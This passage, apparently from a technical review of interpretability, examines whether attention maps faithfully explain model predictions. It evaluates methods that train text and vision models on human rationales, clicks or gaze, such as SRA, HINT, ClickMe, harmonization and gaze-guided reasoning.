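
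The occlusion map may be at fault, because an enlarged heart covers many patches and hiding one of them may change little. But Sadanandan and Behzadan found no positive correlation with any of the fillings they tried in place of grey. For MedGemma, the occlusion map also fell inside the radiologists' boxes more than attention did, so it was probably measuring something real. On a second set of 300 X-ray questions, MedGemma's correlations were slightly positive, at 0.05 to 0.06. The safe conclusion is that attention gave users almost no information about which patches mattered, not that it reliably highlighted the wrong ones.

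The most worrying result for advocates of human-like attention is that fine-tuning made MedGemma's attention look much more like a radiologist's without making it a better guide to what the model depended on. After fine-tuning on all layers, the brightest point of the model's raw attention fell inside the radiologists' outline in 42.9% of cases, up from 7.2%, but the correlation between attention and the occlusion map went from −0.098 to −0.168. The two tests used different X-rays but the same pair of models.

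Both classifiers passed the outline tests, as their heatmaps matched the true outlines significantly better than shuffled ones on every measure. Sadanandan and Behzadan take this as proof that the tests can identify a good map. But the contrast with the other models is less clear than they suggest. For one classifier, the brightest point was inside the outline in 37.5% of cases, fewer than for the fully fine-tuned MedGemma. Adding patches back in the order of one classifier's heatmap beat a random order by only 0.024 on a scale from 0 to 1. The audit also doesn't report how well the classifiers' heatmaps correlate with an occlusion map, so it does not show that any model passes the test its main claim depends on.

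A model can depend on the right region even when no attention map is available. CheXagent, a specialist X-ray model, doesn't expose its attention to the image, so Sadanandan and Behzadan covered either the radiologist's box or a random region of the same size. Covering the box had a much larger effect than covering the random region on the second set of X-rays, but there was no clear difference on the first. This test is arguably more useful to a hospital than a heatmap because it checks the model's dependence directly, but the hospital evidently has to run it on its own kind of images.

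### A practical order for the tests

The order of the tests matters, because an early failure can make a later success meaningless, as with LLaVA-RAD.

1. Remove the image or document entirely. If the answers hardly change, stop, because there is nothing for a map of that input to explain.
2. Fix the map before looking at results: which heads and layers, whether to include vector lengths or gradients, and how to treat sinks. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that no method of scoring inputs is free of assumptions, and that researchers should report theirs, including what they put in place of a hidden part.
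3. Hide the highlighted parts and measure the change in the answer, including its direction. Compare the result with a random map and a trivial one, such as the centre of the image, and try more than one way of hiding.
4. Run the same test on gradients, AT2 or occlusion. If one of them clearly does better, use that instead of attention.
5. Repeat the test on data from another source, and again after any retraining.
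6. Only then compare the map with what people marked. Agreement now says something about the model's evidence, and disagreement is worth investigating.

Attention can be called an explanation when a map fixed in advance predicts, on new examples, which parts of the input would change the answer if they were missing, and does so about as well as the alternatives. AT2 comes close to this standard for the language models on which Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested it. A developer can use it to say which passages an answer depended on, but not how the model used them. Its coefficients are specific to one trained model, so a developer who then trains that model to attend as people do would have to learn them again and repeat the tests.

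## Training text classifiers on the words people mark as reasons

A developer who wants a text classifier to use the evidence people use can train it on their rationales (the words they mark as reasons) as well as their labels. Zaidan and colleagues used annotators' rationales to improve text classification in 2007, and Ross and colleagues later applied the idea to a network's gradients. Recent studies mostly train the attention weights of BERT and similar models to match the rationales. This usually makes the attention map look more human and rarely lowers accuracy much, but there is little evidence that it changes what the predictions depend on.

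### The procedure

1. Collect rationales. Several annotators label each text and mark the words that justify the label.
2. Turn the marks into a target distribution. Chriqui and colleagues count the marks on each word and divide by the total, so a word that three people marked gets three times the weight of a word that one person marked.
3. Add an alignment term to the training loss: total loss = task loss + λ × alignment loss. The setting λ controls how strongly the rationales influence training.
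4. Tune λ on validation texts. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) tries nine values from 0.001 to 10 and uses the classification score to choose among them.
5. Test accuracy, plausibility and faithfulness separately on new texts, and compare the results with the same model at λ = 0 and with a shuffled control.

Suppose annotators marked two words in a sentence, so the target gives 0.5 to each. The model gives them 0.2 and 0.1 and spreads the remaining 0.7 over the other words. With t for the target and w for the model's weights, the cross-entropy is:

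alignment loss = −Σ tⱼ ln wⱼ = −0.5 ln 0.2 − 0.5 ln 0.1 = 1.96 nats

Even a perfect match would leave the cross-entropy at ln 2, or 0.69. The KL divergence subtracts this minimum, which gives 1.26 here, but training with either loss changes the model in the same way. *X-MuTeST* (2026) uses cross-entropy without dividing the marks by their total, which would double the cross-entropy for this sentence to 3.91.

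Training adjusts each word's attention score in proportion to the difference between its weight and its target. The differences are −0.3 and −0.4 for the marked words, so both scores rise, and the second rises faster. The scores of the other words fall. Neither the label nor the prediction appears in this formula, so a model can reduce the alignment loss without changing how it classifies the text.

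If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.80, its task loss is 0.22. With λ = 0.1, the alignment term adds 0.20, about as much as the task loss. With λ = 10, it adds 19.6, so at first training almost entirely optimizes attention alignment.

### Supervised Rational Attention

Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, call their version Supervised Rational Attention (SRA). They trained BERT on HateXplain, a set of 20,148 English posts labelled normal, offensive or hate speech, and a Portuguese BERT on 7,000 Instagram comments. SRA applies the alignment loss to one of BERT's 144 attention heads, and only for offensive or hateful texts that have a rationale.

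The loss is the average squared difference between the head's weights and a mask, which is 1 for each word that at least half of the annotators marked and 0 for the rest. The weights add up to one, so two marked words can't both reach 1. If the sentence in the example had ten words, the loss would be about 0.15 and could not fall below 0.05. SRA's usual strength of 10 is therefore milder than it sounds, and strength settings from different papers aren't comparable.

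The table compares SRA with published results for other BERT models on HateXplain. IoU F1 counts a highlight as a match only if the words marked by both the model and people make up more than half of all the words marked by either. AUPRC measures how well the map ranks the words people marked above the others, without a cut-off. Higher is better for both.

| Model and explanation | Accuracy | IoU F1 | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
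|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, attention | 0.690 | 0.130 | 0.778 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.690 | 0.118 | 0.747 | 0.436 | 0.008 |
| BERT with rationales (2021), attention | 0.698 | 0.120 | 0.626 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| BERT with rationales (2021), LIME | 0.698 | 0.112 | 0.722 | 0.500 | 0.004 |
| SRA, attention | 0.696 | 0.539 | 0.753 | 0.417 | −0.013 |

SRA's IoU F1 is about four times that of ordinary BERT attention and 2.4 times that of the best earlier model, a recurrent network that scored 0.222. But its AUPRC is slightly lower than ordinary BERT's, so much of the improvement may come from how many words the attention map highlights rather than which words it ranks highest.

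These results don't support Eilertsen and colleagues' description of SRA's explanations as more faithful. SRA has the best sufficiency in the table but the lowest comprehensiveness, and LIME, a post-hoc method, scores higher on comprehensiveness when applied to either of the other models. On the Portuguese data, post-hoc explanations of other models scored between 0.57 and 0.95, compared with 0.454 for SRA. These comparisons aren't conclusive, because deletion scores are hard to compare across models. Running LIME on the SRA model would have been a better test.

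Eilertsen and colleagues also varied the strength from 0 to 100. The correlation between attention and the rationales rose from −0.08 to 0.65, and IoU F1 rose from 0.019 to 0.572. Most of that change had occurred by 0.05, the weakest setting above zero. Classification F1 stayed between 0.669 and 0.694 with no clear trend. They conclude that interpretability requires little loss of performance. But the same pattern would appear if the predictions hardly depended on that head's attention. The choice of head within the layer made almost no difference, with IoU F1 ending between 0.53 and 0.55 for all 12.

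One test post, which annotators had labelled hate speech, compares refugees to rabid foxes. SRA's attention moved to the words of the metaphor, and the predicted probability of hate speech rose from 7% to 39%. The model still classified the post as merely offensive, so a reader would have seen sensible highlights alongside the wrong label.

The bias results were mixed. SRA was better than ordinary BERT at telling toxic posts that mention an identity group from normal posts that don't (0.835 against 0.757), but worse at telling toxic from normal posts when both mention a group (0.714 against 0.762). Eilertsen and colleagues credit the rationales for the improvement, but their model scored 0.817 and 0.717 on these tests with the rationale strength set to zero, so most of both differences must come from something else in its training.

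### Whether rationales improve classification

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) tested the method more broadly in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*. They used six datasets in 14 task versions, including classifying sentiment, detecting hate speech and arguments, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They trained four fairly small models (BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo) with and without an alignment loss on the last layer's attention, three times each.

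Training on rationales raised the average F1 in 27 of the 56 combinations of model and task, about what would be expected by chance. The improvement was consistent across runs in only about ten combinations: five for BERT, three for Pythia, two for ModernBERT and none for GPT-Neo. The largest gain was 22%, for ModernBERT on HateXplain, where F1 rose from 0.499 to about 0.61. BERT scored 0.660 on the same task without rationales, so the gain mostly made up for ModernBERT's low initial score.

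The most encouraging result was in argument detection on topics missing from the training data. Training with rationales raised BERT's F1 on these topics by 14%, from 0.692 to about 0.79, compared with a 1% gain on familiar topics. This nearly closed the gap between its scores on familiar and unfamiliar topics. But for the other three models, rationales lowered the average score on unfamiliar topics by 3 to 7%.

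Kamp and colleagues had expected rationales to help most when they were sufficient, meaning that a model could predict the label from the marked words alone. For BERT, the correlation across datasets was moderate and in the expected direction (−0.49, where a lower score means a more sufficient rationale), but with so few datasets it could easily be chance. The other models showed little or no relation. Sufficiency also didn't predict how well a model could learn to pick out the marked words when that was its only training task.

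For individual texts, they found that a high sufficiency score, which is supposed to indicate a poor rationale, tended to go with correct predictions. This is partly because they compute sufficiency for the correct label, not the predicted one. With two classes, the score can then exceed 0.5 only if the model gave the correct label more than 0.5 for the whole text, and so classified it correctly. A score below −0.5 is possible only if the model got the text wrong. BERT's results show exactly these thresholds, which are therefore not evidence about the quality of the rationales.

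Rationales seem to help most when labels are scarce. Chriqui and colleagues trained BERT on 250 restaurant reviews, of which only 1%, or two or three reviews, belonged to the rarer class. Adding rationales raised its AUC, the chance that it ranks a positive review above a negative one, from 0.64 to 0.84. With a balanced set of 250 reviews, the model scored 0.98 with or without rationales. Marked words plausibly help a model that has seen so few examples of a class, but only a control with shuffled marks could show that the content of the marks caused the gain.

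### Why a trained-in match is not evidence

Before a model is trained to align its attention with people's rationales, a match between the two is weak evidence that the model relies on the words people marked. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that it does. If a good match would occur 60% of the time when the model relies on those words and 20% of the time when it doesn't, seeing one raises the probability to 75%. After alignment training, a good match might occur 90% of the time whether or not the model relies on those words, so seeing one would leave the probability at 50%.

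Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, showed that this is a real problem. They trained a transformer to classify sentences from film reviews and aligned its top-layer attention with human rationales. They then measured how well the rationales agreed with attributions from several methods that the training had not targeted. The table shows agreement on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. ALTI and DecompX are methods that trace contributions through all the layers.

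| | No rationales | Top-layer attention aligned | Rollout forced to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, top-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 | 63.2 |
| Agreement, attention rollout | 27.9 | 27.9 | 89.1 |
| Agreement, gradient × input | 50.7 | 50.6 | 67.6 |
| Agreement, ALTI | 59.0 | 64.5 | 87.9 |
| Agreement, DecompX | 58.5 | 58.4 | 76.9 |
| F1, same kind of review | 94.4 | 94.3 | 91.1 |
| F1, longer film reviews | 91.0 | 93.1 | 89.6 |

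Aligning the top layer with the words people marked more than doubled the targeted map's agreement with those words but barely changed the other maps' agreement. The lower layers could still mix in information from unmarked words before the top layer computed its weights. F1 on longer reviews rose, mainly because fewer training runs turned out badly. Greater reliance on the marked words can't explain the rise, since the other methods show hardly any increase in that reliance.

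In the last column, Ferreira and colleagues required the alignment loss for rollout to stay near its minimum. Rollout covers every layer, and agreement rose on every method, so the model probably did rely more on the marked words. It also became less accurate on all the test sets, by about 3 points on the original kind of review and 1.5 to 2.5 on the others. The study covers one model and one task, and a rule derived the training rationales from sentiment labels on phrases. Better rationales might reduce the loss in accuracy. Still, the result is a serious reason to doubt that a model can be made to rely on human evidence without losing accuracy, because the version of the training that lost little accuracy mostly changed the attention map.

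If a model trained to match people's marks also matches them on new texts, it has learned to find words people would mark. To show that its predictions depend on those words, a tester needs a measure that the training didn't target, such as an occlusion test run on both the aligned model and the same model at λ = 0.

### ExpNet

Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a separate network, ExpNet, with only 417 parameters to explain its predictions. For each word, ExpNet takes 24 attention weights from BERT's last layer. Each of the 12 heads supplies one weight from the position that represents the whole sentence to the word, and one in the other direction. ExpNet passes these weights through a hidden layer of 16 units to estimate the probability that a person would mark the word as a reason.

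Mihaila trained ExpNet on two tasks at a time and tested it on the third. The table gives the F1 for picking out the words people marked.

| Task left out of training | Random marking | Best of 12 other methods | ExpNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.258 | 0.350 | 0.398 |
| Grammatical errors | 0.387 | 0.356 | 0.468 |
| Hate speech | 0.293 | 0.396 | 0.473 |

ExpNet, a small network, beats the other methods on all three tasks without training on rationales for the task it is tested on. On grammar, Mihaila reports a 31% improvement over the best of the 12 other methods, but this margin is less secure than it looks because all 12 did worse than random marking and ExpNet's confidence interval reaches down to 0.389. A language model wrote the training rationales for sentiment and grammar, although people marked the test sets.

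ExpNet is the clearest example of why a match with human highlights isn't evidence of faithfulness when it has been trained in. BERT computes the same predictions in the same way with or without ExpNet, so better highlights can't mean that BERT uses better evidence. Mihaila doesn't test faithfulness, arguing that deleting words creates unnatural texts and that plausibility is a more principled measure when people need to understand the result. The objection to deletion is fair, but agreement with people doesn't measure faithfulness. Mihaila also trains and tests ExpNet only on texts that BERT classified correctly. Someone checking a classifier most needs help with the texts it gets wrong, where human-looking highlights could make a mistake more convincing.

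### Signs that the training has failed

Developers can check how well annotators agree before training anything, and poor agreement is a warning. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) report agreement of 0.49 on HateXplain's rationales, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they retrained SRA on randomly sampled words instead of those the majority had marked, IoU F1 was 0.557, slightly higher than the original 0.539. The sample presumably came from words that at least one annotator had marked, since a model could hardly learn to match people from words picked blindly. Even so, taking a majority vote does not seem to have improved the match.

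Rationales can also be too short. On HateXplain, three of Kamp and colleagues' four models did slightly better when they used every word that any annotator had marked rather than only the words that all annotators had marked. Chriqui and colleagues found smaller gains on longer reviews, where annotators agree less.

The labels are sometimes doubtful. Eilertsen and colleagues had the 597 test posts that SRA got wrong reviewed by two researchers, who judged 335 of the labels problematic. Without those posts, F1 rose from 0.682 to 0.796. The higher score shouldn't count as the model's real performance, because removing only errors can't lower the score.

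Another bad sign is when attention changes but predictions don't. When Muscato and colleagues switched to randomly sampled words on the Portuguese comments, IoU F1 fell from 0.716 to 0.373, while accuracy stayed at 0.904. They ran each version only once, but the classifier evidently didn't need that head to attend to the right words.

A gain may also disappear on new data. In *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model, on news sentences in which experts had marked biased wording, on average fewer than two words per sentence. On the validation set, training BERT's attention to match these marks at a strength of 0.5 raised its F1 from 0.818 to 0.824, while a strength of 5 lowered it to 0.764. They chose 0.5, but on the test set it lowered BERT's F1 from 0.829 to 0.805, and BERT's last-layer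 attention matched the marks less well than before. Only the largest RoBERTa model became more accurate. Chen and colleagues also masked the biased words and measured how much of each model's prediction a small set of attention heads could restore. They found no consistent relation between this and agreement with the experts. The test sentences came from the same dataset as the training data, so a developer would need to test such a classifier again before using it on other news sources.

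## Training vision models on where people look

Developers can train vision models to match human attention much as they train text classifiers, by adding an alignment term to the loss. The human signal may be gaze, mouse clicks or boxes drawn around objects. They also have to choose which parts of the network to change, how strictly the model should imitate people, and which controls to run. The controls deserve the most care, because an early success turned out to have little to do with where people look.

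### HINT and the random maps

A model that answers questions about photos can often guess the answer without using the photo. If most bananas in its training data are yellow, it can answer "yellow" even when the bananas in the photo are green. The VQA-CP dataset penalises such guessing by making different answers common in the training and test sets. For example, the most frequent answer to "What sport ...?" might be "tennis" in the training set and "volleyball" in the test set.

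Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, tried to make a model rely more on the image by using Das and colleagues' deblurring maps, which covered about 6% of the training data. The model attends to regions proposed by an object detector, and the maps give each region a human importance score. They trained one version so that its attention weights ranked the regions in the same order as the human scores. In another version, called HINT, they trained the gradients of the correct answer's score to match that order instead. HINT's loss adds up the differences between the gradients for every pair of regions in the wrong order. If people rate two regions 0.9 and 0.3 but the gradients are 0.2 and 0.5, the pair adds 0.3 to the loss. Once the first gradient is larger, the pair adds nothing.

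Training the attention weights did not improve accuracy on VQA-CP (39.4%, compared with 39.5% for the original model), while HINT raised it to 46.7%. Selvaraju and colleagues argue that the layers after attention can still ignore the image even when the weights match people's, whereas a gradient depends on those layers too. Their occlusion test supports this. The effect of hiding a region had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the region's gradient and only 0.10 with its attention weight.

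They also applied HINT to a captioning model. Online workers found the HINT-trained model's maps more reasonable than the original model's in 50% of comparisons and less reasonable in 33%. Both maps accompanied the same correct caption, so the workers were rating how plausible the maps looked.

*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) tested whether the content of the human maps mattered by training HINT on inverted maps, which give the highest scores to the regions people ignored, and on random scores. It also tested a penalty that uses no maps and pushes down the score of every answer, right or wrong, on 1% of the training data.

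| Training | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on test questions | Test questions with yes/no answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84.0% | 40.1% | 41.1% |
| HINT, human maps | 73.9% | 48.2% | 65.2% |
| HINT, inverted maps | 71.2% | 48.0% | 67.2% |
| HINT, random maps | 72.0% | 48.1% | 66.9% |
| Penalty on every answer | 78.0% | 48.9% | 69.8% |

All of these methods gained 8 or 9 points on the test, mostly from yes/no questions. "No" is the more common answer in the training set and "yes" in the test set, so anything that weakens the habit of answering "no" raises the test score. Number questions, which often require the model to find and count objects, improved only from 12.0% to 13.8% with human maps. On VQAv2, which doesn't reverse the common answers, HINT lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%. (Selvaraju and colleagues had reported a small gain on that dataset, but they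 had continued training on all the questions, including those without human maps.)

The human maps did bring the model's gradients somewhat closer to human attention. The correlation was 0.10 with human maps, 0.05 with random ones and 0.01 for the original model. But even with human maps, only 30% of the model's correct answers depended most on one of the three regions people had found most relevant.

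Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, defend this family of methods. They point out that the image features a model receives often lack the relevant information, so the model can't learn to rely on it, and they find much larger benefits once they correct for this. That is a good reason not to give up on the approach, but the original explanation of HINT's gain still doesn't hold, because random maps produced the same gain under the same conditions.

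### Are more accurate image models less human-like?

For object recognition, Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018) collected a better human signal in *Learning what and where to attend*. Players of their online game, ClickMe, painted over the parts of a photo that best identified the object while a network tried to recognise it from those parts. The 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 images.

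In a test of the ClickMe maps, another 120 people had about half a second to decide whether a partly hidden image contained an animal. They reached their best performance once they could see 40% of the features marked in ClickMe, which took up 6% of the pixels. With maps from SALICON, a dataset of mouse movements made while people viewed images without a task, people needed the full image to do as well. The parts of an image that people choose as evidence are therefore probably a better target for training a classifier than the parts they look at when they have no task.

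Linsley and colleagues then added an attention module to ResNet-50 and trained it from scratch on about 329,000 ClickMe examples. Training the module's attention to match the ClickMe maps raised accuracy from 46.1% to 50.7%. The module's maps explained 89% of the explainable variation in the human maps, up from 64%. Using boxes around the objects instead of the ClickMe maps worked less well. Boxes also direct the network to the object, so the detail in the maps probably mattered. ClickMe maps didn't help a ResNet-50 without the module.

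Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, used ClickMe to compare 84 networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photos. They correlated each network's gradient map with the human map and divided by 0.66, the correlation between maps from two halves of the players. DenseNet121 matched best, at 38%. ConvNeXt, the most accurate network at 85.8%, scored 22%, the same as a network with 63% accuracy. Half of the networks matched the human maps no better than an average ClickMe map used for every image.

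Fel and colleagues' remedy, the neural harmonizer, trains a network so that its gradient map resembles the ClickMe map at several levels of blur. A vision transformer's agreement rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its accuracy improved by 4%. VGG16 and ResNet-50 also improved on both measures, while EfficientNetB0 became more human-like but hardly more accurate.

The rise in agreement is weak evidence by itself, since the training was designed to increase it. Stronger evidence came from a test that the training did not target, in which people and networks had to recognise animals with only some of the important features visible. The harmonized transformer used those features in a much more human-like way, while the ordinary transformer needed more of them to decide accurately. This resembles a sufficiency test, and it suggests that the training changed how the network makes decisions as well as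 its map.

The gain in accuracy is less certain. Fel and colleagues compared harmonized networks with networks trained only to classify, so the gain could come from the content of the human maps or from adding an extra loss term. They confirmed that their training settings reproduced the published accuracy of ResNet-50 and VGG16 without harmonization, but they don't mention checking this for the transformer, which gained the most.

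Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found the same decline in human agreement in a larger set of networks, numbering in the hundreds. Agreement with ClickMe rose with accuracy up to a point, then fell sharply. The Peak came from a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist deliberately altered images, and this model captured about half of the variation in the human maps. Linsley, Feng and Serre suggest that the newer networks exploit background textures, overall image statistics and even labels printed in the photo. Like the source tag that helped the horse classifier, these cues can improve scores on ImageNet but are no use elsewhere. Fel and colleagues had already warned that some of the rising accuracy might come from such shortcuts.

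### How much freedom to leave the model

If a developer only has boxes around objects, each box also contains some background. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) compares several losses for this situation, along with different layers and ways of extracting the model's map. A common loss, L1, divides the map by its largest value and then measures its average distance from a target of 1 inside the box and 0 outside. The paper proposes an "energy" loss, which rewards only the share of the map inside the box. Suppose an image has four regions, the first two are in the box, and only the first shows the object. If the map highlights only the first region, L1 penalizes it for leaving out the background in the second, but the energy loss does not.

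| Map over the four regions | Share inside the box (higher is better) | L1 loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |

The second map is the best because it puts all its weight on the object. Yet its L1 loss is no lower than that of the first map, which still relies on a region outside the box, and is higher than that of the third, which gives half its weight to the background inside the box. The energy loss is the same for the second and third maps, so the network can learn for itself which part of the box matters. Rao and colleagues found that this worked even with loosely drawn boxes or with boxes for only 1% of the training images.

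Robots also seem to benefit from loose gaze supervision. In *GazeAct*, Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026) recorded the gaze of 20 people who operated a robot remotely while watching its camera feed. They trained a robot model's attention to resemble the operators' gaze during 12,000 demonstrations. Across 18 real-world tasks, the average success rate rose from 48.1% to 58.6%. Gaze worked best as a soft constraint. Real gaze was also a better target than generic attention patterns, so the content of the human signal seems to have mattered here, as it had not for HINT. Gaze directly helps a robot by showing where the handle it has to grasp or the button it has to press is. It less obviously gives such direct help to a model learning whether to answer "yes" or "no".

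Some evaluations of gaze training are close to circular. In *Gaze-VLM* (2025), which uses video from the wearer's point of view, the share of a model's ten most attended patches that fell within people's gaze rose from 42% to 68% after gaze training. The paper credits this alignment for the model's better performance, but the overlap measures only whether the model learned to match the gaze it was trained on. Similarly, *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) finds that a uniform gaze target leaves attention diffuse, which is what training on that target should produce.

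Developers may not need people to provide the maps. *Learning to Look* uses a vision-language model to generate them from written prompts, and reports that the trained model relies less on planted cues in pictures of digits. This is much cheaper than collecting maps from people, but the target is then another model's estimate of where the evidence lies, which someone would have to check against people.

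### Tuning only the attention weights

The human signal can also be kept away from most of the network. In *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, Ethan Knights changed only the self-attention weights of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which make up about a third of its parameters. The training used 10,000 images from SALICON and the loss

loss = (change in the final summary vector) + KL(human map, attention rollout)

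The last layer computes the class from the final summary vector. The first term penalises any difference from the original model's vector, and the second pulls the attention map towards the human one. Knights gave the two terms equal weight, didn't search for a better setting, and trained a shuffled control in the same way.

The tuned model matched human attention more closely than the original and the shuffled control on all five metrics. Knights also measured three human tendencies: attending more to people and animals than to other things, more to small objects than to large ones, and concentrating attention in a few places. The first two rows of the table give differences in attention per pixel, multiplied by 10,000. Entropy is lower when attention is more concentrated.

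| Tendency | People | Original | Shuffled control | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and animals over other things | 0.077 | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.029 |
| Small over large objects | 0.030 | −0.007 | −0.0004 | 0.009 |
| Entropy (bits) | 14.99 | 15.42 | 15.41 | 15.38 |

The preference for people and animals moved only about 14% of the way to the human level, and half of that movement also occurred in the shuffled control. Knights concludes that the correct maps amplified this preference more than shuffled maps did, but the test compares only attention to people and animals (0.36 against 0.34). The tuned model also gave more attention to inanimate objects (0.33 against 0.31), so it may largely have shifted attention from the background to objects of every kind. The change in the preference for small objects is more convincing, since that preference reversed direction and moved about 43% of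 the way to the human level.

Accuracy held on ImageNet, on distorted versions of its images and on ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual angles and against varied backgrounds. Knights reports this as Bayes factors, which for ImageNet means the results were 222 times more probable if the two models were equally accurate than if they differed.

This is good evidence that the model's attention can change without reducing its accuracy, but the training loss was designed to produce that outcome. It kept the classifier's input nearly constant while changing the attention, much as Wiegreffe and Pinter had trained a text model to keep its predictions while changing its attention. The transformer's unchanged accuracy therefore doesn't show that it now classifies images using evidence more like what people use.

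Knights reports no occlusion test or other test of faithfulness, and infers interpretability from the model's resemblance to people, arguing that they can understand its attention through "the same psychological constructs that explain human gaze". Knights rejects the objection that the model merely learned to copy human maps, because its preference reversed to favour small objects, which Knights takes as a sign of a real change in its representations. This reply is weak because the human maps favour small objects, so copying them would also reverse the preference, and because the loss penalised changes in the final representation.

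The same approach failed on ResNet-50, where ImageNet accuracy fell from 80.3% to 68.7% and the correlation with human attention fell from 0.39 to 0.11. Knights takes this to mean that transformers are uniquely suited to the method because their attention is separate from the features they compute. However, the lost accuracy doesn't show that imitating human attention harms performance, because the network didn't learn to imitate it. Knights also used a different set-up for ResNet-50, tuning the whole last block, including the features it computes, using Grad-CAM maps, and giving the human maps a hundredth of the weight. Fel and colleagues made a ResNet-50 both more accurate and more human-like, so the architecture can't be the whole explanation.

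### Using gaze to guide written reasoning

Sarch, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, used human gaze to train a model's written reasoning instead of its attention weights. They tracked the eyes of 58 people who answered questions about charts, counted objects and searched crowded images over 7,109 trials. A large vision-language model received the image, the question and the list of fixations, but not the answer, and wrote reasoning whose steps cite locations in the image. After filtering out wrong or confused examples, Sarch and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to produce such reasoning from the image and question alone.

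They varied how strictly the large model had to follow the fixations. It commented on every fixation, commented on only some, or treated the fixations as hints it could ignore or add to. In a second stage, they trained the smaller model with reinforcement learning and no gaze data, rewarding correct answers and a valid format. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks and agreement with people's gaze on new images, in bits per fixation over a uniform map.

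| Use of fixations | Accuracy | Agreement | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Agreement after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2% | 0.71 | 68.8% | 0.99 |
| Every fixation | 55.9% | 1.04 | 65.3% | 1.03 |
| Every fixation, shuffled | 55.8% | 0.01 | not tested | not tested |
| Selection only | 62.8% | 0.82 | 67.3% | 0.99 |
| Flexible guidance | 65.3% | 0.84 | 68.8% | 1.15 |
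| Flexible guidance, shuffled | 63.4% | 0.68 | not tested | not tested |

Before any of this training, Qwen3-VL-8B had an accuracy of 55.5% and an agreement of 0.46. The human reference, which compares two halves of the gaze data, was 1.97. Training on the raw fixations combined with what participants said aloud lowered accuracy to 50.2%.

Commenting on every fixation produced the most human-like locations but lowered accuracy by 8.3 points compared with using no gaze. In the shuffled control, fixations from the wrong images gave almost exactly the same accuracy, so the drop comes from having to write something about every point, not from where people look. People look back and forth partly because they can hold only so much in memory, and a model that reproduces each look tends to re-examine what it has already found. Sarch and colleagues observed that this often led to confusion and repeated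 loops. Some of the drop may also come from their procedure, since they generated the strict versions in three stages and the flexible and no-gaze versions in one.

With flexible guidance, correct fixations gave 1.9 points more accuracy than shuffled ones, so their content helped, but only 1.1 points more than using no gaze. Shuffling reduced agreement much less than in the strict version, presumably because the large model was instructed to rely on the image whenever it conflicted with the fixations.

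After reinforcement learning, flexible guidance lost its advantage in accuracy, tying with no gaze at 68.8%. The model trained with flexible guidance still agreed more with human gaze, at 1.15 bits against 0.99. More surprisingly, the no-gaze model's agreement also rose, from 0.71 to 0.99 bits, without training on any human data. In ImageNet classification, higher accuracy eventually came with less human-like evidence. Here accuracy and agreement rose together, perhaps because a model can't read a value from a chart or find a particular person without locating the same things people look for.

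The three gaze versions ranked in the same order for two other models, Gemma 3 4B and MiMo-VL-7B. Sarch and colleagues didn't report a no-gaze version of either model, so these results support imitating gaze flexibly rather than strictly, but don't show that gaze itself helped.

The paper's measure of agreement covers only the locations a model reports in its text. It leaves out the order and duration of fixations and the model's internal attention. The paper includes a few images in which internal attention falls on the reported locations, but it doesn't compare the two systematically.

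In a separate check, the language model GPT-6.1-Sol judged whether the reported locations matched the claims attached to them, using one randomly chosen location and its claim for each of 1,500 questions. After reinforcement learning, the claim was true and the location was on or near its target in 74.9% of cases with flexible guidance and 70.5% without gaze. Two people who judged 100 of the same outputs agreed with GPT-6.1-Sol on this measure 86% and 84% of the time.

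More reliable citations help people check the model's work, because they more often point to what the text describes. But the answer may not have depended on the cited evidence. A model could compute its answer early and then cite true but irrelevant details. The two models were equally accurate even though one cited the image more reliably, which suggests that the citations and the answers are at least partly independent.

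### When imitation costs accuracy

Models can learn human-like attention with little drop in performance when training leaves the path from the image to the answer mostly unchanged. Knights's loss function held the classifier's input nearly constant, and the version of HINT that trained only attention weights performed about the same as before. Ferreira and colleagues found the same with text when they aligned only the top layer. In these cases, stable performance is no reason to think that the model now uses better evidence.

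Imitating human attention reduces a model's performance when it includes habits that people need and models don't, such as looking at the same thing repeatedly. It can also reduce performance when the training target marks the relevant evidence too coarsely, as with a loss that requires equal attention to everything in a box. Developers can avoid both problems by penalising the model's reliance on clearly irrelevant regions and leaving its attention unconstrained elsewhere.

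If training changes the evidence a model uses, the effect on accuracy depends on the test data. Rao and colleagues used a dataset in which every landbird in training appears on land and every waterbird on water, while the test set mixes them. Guiding the network towards the birds with a small number of bounding boxes improved its accuracy on the mixed images. If the test set had kept the same pairing as the training set, the background would still have been a useful cue, and ignoring it could have lowered accuracy.

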